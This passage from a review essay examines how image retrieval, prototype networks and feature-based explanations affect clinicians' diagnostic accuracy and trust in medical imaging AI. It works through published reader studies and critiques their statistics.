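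Two other studies used larger groups of readers. AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Choe and colleagues with eight readers, including two doctors who weren't radiologists. Rumberger and colleagues report that accuracy in that study rose from 46.1% to 60.9%. Spada and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which nine readers looked for a scarring pattern called usual interstitial pneumonia in 100 scans. Retrieval improved their accuracy and their agreement with each other at every level of experience. Spada and colleagues also report that the retrieval system in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, by Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2023), cut reading time by 31.3%, with only a trend towards higher accuracy.

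| Study | Readers | Readers without retrieval could use | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues (2020) | 302, skin | Nothing | – | No improvement |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists, orbit | Usual references | 63.2% | 73.6% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents, lungs | Nothing | 17.6 points | 32.0 points |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 novices, lungs | Nothing | 18%, 28%, 44% | 84%, 82%, 90% |
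| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents, lungs | Usual references | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 of mixed experience, lungs | Usual references | 46.1% | 60.9% |

Radiology departments have barely adopted retrieval. Spada and colleagues say in their review that no commercial system exists for clinical radiology. This seems too strong, since Böttcher and colleagues tested a Siemens search tool inside commercially available software, but the review is probably right that few hospitals use one. The obstacles it lists include the shortage of archives with confirmed diagnoses and the privacy risk of showing real patients' scans, which is greatest for the rare diseases where retrieval seems most useful.

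### Why the results differ

The rarity of the diseases is probably part of the explanation. A radiologist who has never seen a particular orbital tumour may not think of it, and a retrieved case can supply its name. Tschandl and colleagues' readers were already given all seven possible answers, which most dermatologists know well. But nobody has varied rarity while keeping the display the same. One result from the orbital study also doesn't fit this explanation well, because the clearest gain was on cases that radiologists rated as easy. However, they rated the cases after using the tool, which may have made some seem easier.

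Reference text could explain some of the benefit in the lung studies. Haubold and colleagues' tool, Pogarell and colleagues' tool and the Siemens software all came with medical information about the retrieved diseases. A novice who triples their score with such a tool may have learned more from the text than from the images, especially if they had no references in the first session. The two lung studies in the table with the largest gains are also the only two in which readers had nothing to consult without the tool. The text can't explain all of the benefit, because the radiologists in the orbital study could look up references with or without retrieval and still did better with retrieval.

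Clinicians' experience doesn't explain the difference in results well. Novices gained most with lung images, but Park and colleagues found benefits at every level of experience. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, only the resident with less experience of chest CT improved, but the comparison included only two people, so it is weak evidence. Tschandl and colleagues tested many inexperienced readers but found no overall gain from retrieval.

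In the skin lesion study, retrieval did worse than the alternative it was compared with, and it also gave no improvement over readers' unaided answers. However, none of the lung or orbital results above compares retrieval with a plain list of class probabilities. This matters because the orbital and Siemens tools list diseases in order of similarity, which is close to what a classifier gives. Readers could have improved by reading the names at the top of the list and ignoring the pictures. They could not do this with the skin display, which gave every diagnosis equal space.

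Researchers could test whether similar past cases help clinicians by giving one group a ranked list of possible diseases, a second group the same list with images from similar cases, and a third the list with randomly chosen images of each disease. If the second group did no better than the first, the similar images would not be helping. If the third did as well as the second, a good atlas of disease images would be enough, and the system would not need to search for the closest match.

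The time available may matter too. Readers in the skin study spent about five seconds on an image, often on a phone, whereas radiologists in the orbital study spent more than four minutes per case at a workstation. Looking through similar cases triples the time the skin readers need but adds little to the radiologists' time.

The size of the gains in the lung studies is also less certain than it looks. In the Haubold, Pogarell and Böttcher studies, readers worked first without retrieval and then with it weeks or months later, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Rumberger and colleagues avoided this by varying the order and giving each radiologist new cases, and they found a smaller improvement.

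### Trust, confidence and usefulness

Supporters of retrieval often claim that it builds trust, but there is little data behind this. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Deep learning can improve the diagnostic accuracy of interstitial lung disease*, the commentator Wielputz gave the opinion that clinicians prefer supporting images to an unexplained list of diagnoses, and that this "creates confidence in such systems". The only trust ratings among these results come from Cai and colleagues' 12 pathologists, who compared two versions of retrieval.

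Other researchers asked clinicians how confident they were in their own diagnoses. In the orbital study, radiologists reported sufficient or high confidence in 77.8% of cases with the tool and 73.6% without it. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, the residents had low confidence in 8 of 28 readings with retrieval and 13 of 28 without it, for the same patients. They had high confidence in 9 readings either way. Neither result shows what the clinicians thought of the software.

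Böttcher and colleagues also asked whether the software had been relevant to each decision. When they had to use it, the residents said yes for 39.3% of cases. An expert with more than ten years of experience said yes for 27 of 28. For 8 of the 24 abnormal scans, the expert's first search result did not match any pattern in the area they had selected. Since the expert said no only once, they must have rated the software as relevant for at least seven of those eight. A clinician can evidently find a search useful even when the first result is wrong, perhaps because later results or the attached text help.

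## Explaining by prototypes and by named visual features

When software shows similar past cases next to a neural network's class probabilities, the cases usually have no influence on those probabilities. Some researchers have therefore built networks whose explanation is part of the calculation. A prototype network reaches its diagnosis by comparing the new image with stored pieces of training images. Other networks first detect features that clinicians already have names for, such as grey patterns in a mole, and base the diagnosis on them.

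### How a prototype network reaches its answer

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, and tested it on bird photographs. In one example, the network compares the head of a clay-coloured sparrow with stored heads of two species, and the similarity score is 3.954 for its own species and 1.447 for Brewer's sparrow. Chen and colleagues liken this to a radiologist comparing a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

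The calculation has four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each with its own feature vector $z$.
2. For each prototype $p_j$, the network calculates the squared distance to every patch, $d^2 = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$.
3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps the highest one: $s_j = \max_z \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$. The tiny number $\epsilon$ keeps the result finite when the match is perfect.
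4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score for each diagnosis $c$: $y_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j$. These scores become class probabilities in the usual way.

In an invented example, a network describes each patch by three numbers instead of the usual 128 or more. If a patch is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and a prototype is (0.6, 0.2, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.09 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.25. With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, the similarity is about 1.61. The network has two prototypes for melanoma and two for naevus. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own diagnosis and −0.5 for the other, the starting weights Chen and colleagues used.

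| Prototype | Squared distance to closest patch | Similarity | Added to melanoma score | Added to naevus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma 1 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.61 | −0.80 |
| Melanoma 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.35 |
| Naevus 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.49 | 0.98 |
| Naevus 2 | 2.00 | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.41 |
| Total | | | 1.61 | 0.24 |

The class probabilities are 0.80 for melanoma and 0.20 for naevus.

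Prototypes start out as adjustable numbers, like the network's other parameters. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes how training adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong answers. A clustering penalty pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's class, and a separation penalty pushes the image's patches away from prototypes of other classes. Nobody has to mark the important parts of the training images.

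The network then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training image of the same class, so that the display can show the patch. This replacement could change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how much it can worsen them if the prototypes move only slightly. Finally, the network adjusts the weights. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the software enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and overlays it as a heatmap. The heatmap shows which part of the new image most resembles the prototype.

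### What a matching patch explains

The displayed patches affect the result. In the example, deleting the first melanoma prototype would lower the melanoma score to 0 and raise the naevus score to 1.04, reversing the diagnosis. Deleting a retrieved image added only for illustration would not change the result. Chen and colleagues draw the same contrast between prototypes and heatmaps produced after training.

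However, a matching patch doesn't show why it matched. Two patches of skin may share a colour, a texture or an edge, and the feature vectors used to compare them have no more clinical meaning than those in any other network. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents an additional method for explaining the prototypes themselves. The patch's location is also as rough as in a Grad-CAM heatmap, and its feature vector can depend on pixels outside the patch because earlier layers mix information from neighbouring areas.

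Prototypes can also show the background instead of the anatomy. The training penalties favour any patch that is common in images of one diagnosis and rare in the others, whatever it depicts. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that rulers and surgical skin marks in photographs of skin can be correlated with the diagnosis.

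Suppose doctors usually put a ruler next to moles that worry them, and one of the melanoma prototypes ends up as a piece of ruler. The network is then given an image of a harmless mole with a ruler beside it. The ruler is at a squared distance of 0.01 from its prototype, a similarity of 4.61. The mole is at 0.1 from a naevus prototype, a good match with a similarity of 2.40. With only these two prototypes, the melanoma score is about 3.4 and the naevus score about 0.1, so the network gives melanoma a probability of 0.96. This happens because rulers look much more alike than moles do, and the logarithm in the formula gives near-perfect matches a much higher similarity than good ones.

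A clinician who saw that a model had matched a ruler in the image to a ruler in a prototype would know to ignore the diagnosis. A prototype showing a patch of ordinary skin or the dark space beside a fetal head would be harder to judge, because the patch might be background or might contain something subtle. Chen and colleagues trained their model on photographs of birds, cropped to remove much of the background. But cropping medical images can also remove evidence, such as the sun-damaged skin around an actinic keratosis.

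### Ten clinicians and 65 fetal scans

Nicolson and colleagues had nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimate gestational age, first on their own, then with a prototype-based network's estimates, and finally with its explanations as well.

ProtoPNet sorts images into classes, so the researchers had to adapt it to predict gestational age as a number. They divided the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges, most of them two weeks wide, with five prototypes each. Because fetuses close in age look alike, the researchers dropped the separation penalty and let a prototype count towards several ages. They also set small weights to zero, which left 34 of the 65 prototypes.

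The display showed four prototypes for each estimate. Nicolson and colleagues report in their supplement that these four accounted for 78.5% of the network's score on average, compared with 43.1% before they removed the small weights. The display therefore left out about a fifth of the score, although the main attraction of a prototype network is that its whole calculation can be shown.

| Average over ten clinicians | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
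|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the network's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The estimate alone reduced the error by a third (p = 0.008). Adding the explanation had no significant effect on error, reliance or trust, though trust probably fell if it changed at all. The explanation raised confidence significantly, but only by 0.06 points. The clinicians became less comfortable with using machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice, and their average rating fell from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 after it (p = 0.046).

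Ten clinicians are too few to show that explanations make no difference. Nicolson and colleagues tested the change in error as if different people had taken part in each session, although the same clinicians took part in each. A paired calculation from the changes they published for each clinician gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the true effect could be a useful benefit or a slight harm.

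The average also combines very different responses. With explanations, six clinicians improved by between 0.2 and 7.1 days, while four got worse by between 0.4 and 4.6 days. Some of these changes follow from how closely each clinician followed the network, whose own error was only 9.4 days. One clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing its estimates. Neither change shows that the clinician used the explanations to tell good estimates from bad ones. Agreement also doesn't explain every change, because a third clinician improved by 7.1 days while rarely agreeing with the network in either session.

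Four clinicians found the explanations helpful and six did not. Before seeing any explanations, the six rated the accuracy of the network's estimates at 4.17 out of 5 on average. Afterwards, they rated the same estimates at 2.83. The other four's average rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.50. With such small groups, these changes could be due to chance, but they suggest that an explanation someone finds odd can make a good estimate seem less accurate.

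Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues infer that clinicians were aware of whether the explanations helped them. They may be right, but they tested 47 factors on ten people, so about two would look significant by chance. Three did, and all three were answers to similar questions about the explanations. None of the answers clinicians gave before the final session, including their age and years of experience, predicted who would benefit.

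The clinicians' written comments suggest why so many disliked the display. One said the heatmaps and boxes were often unrelated to the test image, and that a box might cover the back of the skull in one picture and the forehead in another. Another couldn't understand why some explanations came from pregnancies at a completely different age. This could be a side effect of letting one prototype count towards several ages, which makes sense mathematically but looks like a mistake to a sonographer. A third said that proof of accuracy was all the explanation they needed, a position close to that of Ghassemi and colleagues.

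The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally work out gestational age by comparing measurements such as head circumference with a growth chart. Hardly anyone estimates it by eye, so the clinicians had no established visual method to compare with the network's. None reported experience with heatmaps either. Explanations of the form "this looks like that" might work better for a disease that radiologists already recognise by its appearance.

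Practice over the three sessions could explain the small gain in accuracy, but it's a less likely reason for the apparent fall in trust. Trust may have fallen because the clinicians had more time to notice the network's mistakes.

### Naming the features that dermatologists use

If clinicians find visual similarity vague, an explanation can use their own vocabulary. Chanda and colleagues built a system that distinguishes melanomas from naevi, names the features it has found, and outlines each one on the photograph. They did this because a bright area on an ordinary heatmap doesn't show which feature in that area the network used.

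The researchers asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images. The dermatologists knew the correct diagnosis, picked the features that supported it from a fixed list, and marked where those features were. The melanoma features include thick branching lines, grey patterns and black dots near the edge, and the naevus features include a single pattern in a single colour.

A network then learned to detect the features rather than the disease. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, a rule similar to the seven-point checklist dermatologists already use. The display lists the features, describes the evidence for each as strong or weaker, and outlines the region Grad-CAM marks as most important for each. Chanda and colleagues chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion.

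This makes part of the reasoning easy to check. If the system diagnoses melanoma because of two features and the dermatologist sees that one is missing, the rule no longer supports the diagnosis. But the dermatologist still can't see how the network detected "grey patterns". The outlines also look sensible partly because training penalized the network when its Grad-CAM heatmap differed from the regions the dermatologists had marked, much as other networks are trained to match radiologists' gaze. Chanda and colleagues accept that this penalty may stop the network from finding patterns that people overlook.

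The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same design. Chanda and colleagues conclude that explanations need not reduce accuracy. With 196 test images, the margin of error is about five percentage points for each network, so a small reduction is still possible.

They also measured how far the system's reasons matched those of clinicians, using the Dice coefficient:

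$$D = \frac{2 \times \text{features named by both}}{\text{features named by the system} + \text{features named by the clinician}}$$

If the system names three features, the clinician names two, and they share one, $D$ is 2/5, or 0.4. $D$ averaged 0.27 between the system and clinicians, and 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment. A fairer description would be that dermatologists often give different reasons for the same lesion, and the system differs from them about as much as they differ from each other.

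### Melanoma diagnosis in three phases

Chanda and colleagues tested the system with 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. In the first phase, each participant diagnosed 15 images without help, naming and marking the features they had used. At least two weeks later they saw the same lesions with the system's diagnosis, and at least two weeks after that they saw them with the diagnosis and its explanation. Nobody told them that the lesions were the same.

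| Average | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1–10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

As with the fetal scans, the system's diagnosis improved accuracy, and the explanation added a small gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 participants improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Participants overall agreed with the system slightly more often (p = 0.009). Their agreement also rose when the system was wrong, though not significantly (p = 0.126), so the study can't rule out that the explanations made errors more persuasive.

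The increases in trust and confidence were statistically significant but much smaller than the published percentages suggest. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence. Judging by the averages elsewhere in the paper, trust rose from 6.72 to 6.95 and confidence from 7.52 to 7.78, or about 3.5% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average percentage change is +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

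Participants' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the system than on whether they saw an explanation. It averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed, so part of the rise in trust may reflect the rise in agreement. The certainty shown with the explanations had no effect on trust, which averaged 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence and 6.96 when it didn't. That's disappointing, because showing uncertainty is meant to help clinicians know when to be careful.

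Chanda and colleagues expected participants to trust the system more when it gave the same reasons as they had. Among the 871 cases in which participant and system reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between trust and overlap in reasoning was 0.087. A correlation that small means that overlap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. It was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.10 when both diagnosed a naevus. (The paper gives the number of shared melanoma diagnoses as 366 in one place and 567 in another, but only 366 fits the total.)

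Many participants didn't agree with the system's most common reason for diagnosing a naevus, which plausibly explains the naevus result. That reason was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like melanoma. One of the 14 annotators had chosen this label for most naevi, and the network learned to do the same. Explanations in clinicians' terms can therefore still reflect how one person uses those terms.

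### Four levels of explanation for breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether more explanation is better. Their 28 participants, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. After ten images without help, they went through four levels of support in a fixed order, with ten images at each:

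- the system's diagnosis
- the diagnosis and the class probabilities
- the same information and the estimated location of the tumour
- the same again, with the location divided into areas of high and low confidence

None of the levels used prototypes, similar cases or named features. The system was right 81% of the time.

The clinicians were more accurate with any of the four levels of detail than when working alone. Accuracy was about 74% with the diagnosis only and didn't rise when the system added class probabilities. It was 7.3 percentage points lower when the system also showed the tumour's location (p = 0.005) and 6.8 points lower at the most detailed level (p = 0.009). Trust didn't change significantly at any level. The clinicians found the most detailed level harder to understand than the plain diagnosis and took longer over it.

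The fixed order also weakens this comparison. The clinicians saw the most detailed explanations last, when they may have been tired, and any difference in difficulty between the sets of images would affect the results. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest of the four versions was the best. Their data support this for their own display, but a badly placed outline could do harm that an accurate one would not.

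*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports further results from the same researchers. Its participant details and several of its figures match the earlier paper, so it appears to describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Clinicians reported more stress when the system showed the tumour's location, but no significant change in mental effort. They trusted the system less when its highest class probability was below 90%, whereas the dermatologists did not respond to uncertainty in this way.

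Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high probabilities led clinicians to rely on the system too much, but the evidence is doubtful. They state in the abstract that high probabilities substantially increased trust, yet they report no significant increase in the results (p = 0.169). Their claim about accuracy rests on a fall of 1.5 percentage points for high probabilities (p = 0.020), while the fall for low probabilities was 8.7 points (p = 0.675). These two p-values were probably swapped, since exchanging them gives both estimates nearly the same margin of error, as in the paper's other comparisons. If so, the significant fall in accuracy occurred when the system was unsure, most likely because those images were harder.

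### Students playing patients

Examples of past cases raised trust in a study of lay people. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, asked 113 undergraduates to play patients with stomach trouble who consult a simulated diagnostic chatbot. Over six imaginary weeks, the chatbot's diagnosis changed from a suspected infection to irritable bowel syndrome and finally to coeliac disease, which was correct. The students received either no explanation, written reasons alone, or written reasons with charts or with examples of similar patients.

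In the middle two weeks, when the first diagnoses were failing, students who saw examples or charts trusted the chatbot more than those who got no explanation. Trust did not differ significantly before that or once the chatbot had found the right answer. Examples worked no better than charts, and written reasons alone did not raise trust significantly.

An explanation may thus matter most when a system seems to be making mistakes. Alam and Mueller see this as a benefit, because a real patient might otherwise abandon a system that had made a reasonable first guess. But the students lacked the medical knowledge to judge whether the guess was reasonable, and the researchers had scripted the chatbot to be right in the end. The same explanations might have maintained the students' trust in a chatbot that kept being wrong. The students also made no diagnoses, so the experiment did not measure diagnostic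 accuracy, and their reactions are a poor guide to how clinicians would react.

### Why trust rose in one study and not in another

The results for clinicians look less contradictory on a common scale. The last column below gives the change in trust as a percentage of the range of possible ratings.

| Study | Clinicians | What the explanation added | Change in trust | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
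| Chanda and colleagues | 116 | Named features with outlines | +0.23 | +3% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | Matching patches with heatmaps | −0.30 | −8% |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 | Class probabilities | −0.05 | −1% |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 | Probabilities and tumour location | +0.06 | +1% |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 | Probabilities, location and confidence areas | −0.15 | −4% |

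Differences in sample size explain much of the difference in statistical significance. Chanda and colleagues had 1,714 pairs of ratings and could detect a rise of 3%. The breast study had a margin of error of about plus or minus 4% of the scale, so a rise as small as the dermatologists' would not have been statistically significant. With ten participants, Nicolson and colleagues could have detected only a much larger change.

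Nicolson and colleagues asked for an opinion of the algorithm as a whole at the end of each session, whereas the other two teams asked about trust after every image. Trust in a single diagnosis is hard to separate from agreement with it. In the breast study, the correlation between the two was 0.85, so clinicians who said they trusted a diagnosis may mostly have meant that they would have made it too.

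The content of the explanations probably matters too. Dermatologists could check for grey patterns because they already look for them, while sonographers had to work out what two patches of skull had in common. The melanoma study offers some support for this. Participants with more experience of dermoscopy, the close-up examination of skin lesions, tended to gain more accuracy from the explanations, although the correlation was only 0.2. People who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the diagnosis, but they lost the most accuracy when explanations were added, perhaps because they then had to interpret a list of technical features as well.

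## Whether visual explanations help when the AI is wrong

When Chanda and colleagues added explanations to their melanoma system, dermatologists agreed with it slightly more often, possibly including when it was wrong. A useful explanation should make wrong advice easier to reject. If a model's diagnosis is pneumonia but the heatmap is brightest over the shoulder, or if the example case shown looks nothing like the patient's, the clinician has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

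A visual explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. A box around a slightly hazy patch of lung suggests the patch matters, and a clinician who had ignored it may now see pneumonia there. Example cases carry a similar risk, because chest X-rays look much alike to someone searching for similarities.

A visual explanation can be hard to use even if it looks odd more often when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the heatmap looks odd for 60% of the wrong diagnoses and 20% of the right ones. A clinician who rejected every diagnosis with an odd heatmap would reject 12 wrong diagnoses and 16 right ones, and would still accept 8 wrong ones whose heatmaps looked sensible. An odd heatmap is therefore a reason to re-examine the case, and the benefit depends on what the clinician then finds.

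### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

A 2022 experiment compared the two kinds of display among 220 American physicians, most of them still in training. Of the 220, 132 were radiologists and the rest specialized in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious assistant, which the researchers described as comparable to an expert. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

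One group of physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw global explanations, which were typical X-rays of the suggested disease with a note that the software had found them similar to the patient's. Radiologists had drawn the boxes and picked the examples by hand. The physicians looked at the patient's X-ray first, then saw the advice and could accept, edit or reject it.

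| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians were clearly more accurate with boxes than with example images. The gap was widest for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with an example. Unlike an image of another patient's fracture, a box shows where to look for a small crack.

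When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong with either display. The small difference between the displays could easily be chance, since its margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way. The physicians also spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, so there is no sign that the explanations prompted them to check the wrong advice more carefully.

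Across all cases, physicians who saw boxes were right 75.7% of the time, and the advice they received was right 75.3% of the time. They corrected about as many errors in the advice as they introduced. Physicians who saw example images were right 70.7% of the time, less often than if they had copied the advice.

These errors cannot all be attributed to the advice, because nobody recorded a diagnosis before the advice appeared and some of the cases were hard. When the assistant called the rib fracture a lung nodule, only 8 of 58 physicians gave the right answer, but many of the others might have missed the fracture without any advice. Because no group received advice without an explanation, the experiment can show which display was better, but not whether either was better than no explanation.

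The researchers measured trust from behaviour instead of asking about it. Their measure, "simple trust", is how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the time spent considering the advice. A physician who agreed completely after 10 seconds would score higher than one who did so after 25, and one who quickly went against the advice would get a negative score. Boxes produced more simple trust than example images, whether the advice was right or wrong.

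The researchers describe this quick agreement as reliance without verification. That's a fair worry when the advice is wrong, but some of the physicians who agreed quickly may have checked the advice first, because checking a box on the patient's own X-ray is faster than comparing two X-rays. The physicians didn't seem to notice a difference between the two displays, since their ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their own diagnoses did not differ significantly.

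### Heatmaps from a biased model

The boxes in that experiment supported the advice even when it was wrong. A fairer test of explanations would use a faulty model whose heatmaps reveal the fault. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan ran such a test and published it in *JAMA* in 2023.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure. According to Miliard, in *JAMA research*, they assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

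One biased model assigned a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction.

| Change from unaided accuracy (about 73%) | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
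| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

HealthDay (2023) reports that the difference of about two points between the biased model with and without heatmaps was not statistically significant. The heatmaps may have reduced the harm slightly, by about a fifth at best. The benefit was about the same size with the standard model, which had no bias to expose.

If the averages are accurate, then without heatmaps, biased predictions for about one patient in five would cancel out the gains from the standard model. With heatmaps, it would take about one in three. That would be a useful improvement, but it rests on two small differences, and the one for biased advice could be due to chance.

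Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". This is difficult here because a clinician who sees that the ribs and spine are bright still has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age.

### When the explanation is better or worse than the advice

Real heatmaps vary in quality, and some wrong diagnoses come with a sensible heatmap. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment designed around this variation. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, though most were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, or the finding with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

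Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the middle, which gives four situations:

| | AI is wrong | AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated low | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation rated high | Misleading | Convincing |

On average, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, but this average combines effects in opposite directions. With heatmaps, accuracy fell by 4.9 points in the misleading and confusing situations, where the quality of the explanation didn't match the quality of the advice. In the revealing and convincing situations, a heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. The heatmaps evidently influenced participants, but helped only when good explanations accompanied right advice and bad explanations accompanied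 wrong advice.

Written explanations were riskier than heatmaps when the AI was wrong. Participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants were also about 10 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a highly rated written explanation than when it came with no explanation.

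The participants still liked the text best. They ranked heatmaps last and thought the version with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the version with text, although both used the same model. A hospital that chose its display based on clinicians' preferences would have picked text, which most often led them to accept errors.

This is the best evidence here that a heatmap can help someone reject wrong advice, but it is limited because the clinician can't know in advance whether the heatmap is revealing or misleading. Kayser and colleagues also made many comparisons, several of which only just reached significance, so the individual figures are less certain than the general pattern.

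*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested only correct advice, with or without marks on the X-ray, so it couldn't show these effects.

### Bad heatmaps or untrained users

Defenders of explanations can argue that these experiments tested bad explanations or people who didn't know how to use them. The deletion tests on breast scans give some support to the first point, because they showed that heatmaps can misrepresent what the model relied on. A clinician can't catch an error by looking at a heatmap that has little to do with how the model made it.

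But this doesn't account well for the biased models. Their heatmaps pointed to the bones, which did carry the age information the models used. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though the heatmaps were informative about the fault. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, radiologists made the boxes and example images by hand for a fictitious assistant, so there was no model for them to represent faithfully. The results show that a plausible picture doesn't protect physicians from wrong advice, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a faithful picture of a failing model, which might look stranger.

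Even a faithful heatmap would solve only part of the problem. If a model mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for pneumonia, the heatmap will highlight the shadow, and the clinician will still have to decide what it is.

The argument about training is harder to dismiss. Physicians in the 2022 experiment had only a tutorial and one practice case, which is little preparation for recognising how these systems fail. In the biased-model study, a short lesson on what bright bones might mean could have changed the result. Medical students got better at recognising actinic keratosis after experts explained what a pattern in the heatmaps meant.

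A proper test would train some clinicians and not others, then show both groups wrong advice with and without explanations. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* has a fairly similar design. It combines two kinds of introductory tutorial with explained or unexplained advice on lung nodules. However, all the radiologists get a tutorial, so there is no untrained group for comparison.

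### Diagrams and written reasoning

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for conversational AI to present its reasons: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and text with the key evidence highlighted. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung lesions, choosing from three possible answers. The AI gave wrong suggestions more often in half the blocks of cases than in the other half.

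| | Accuracy | Time per case | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93.0 s | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 105.7 s | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88.2 s | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 91.7 s | 4.17 |
| More reliable AI | 97.5% | 87.6 s | 4.66 |
| Less reliable AI | 95.5% | 101.7 s | 2.72 |

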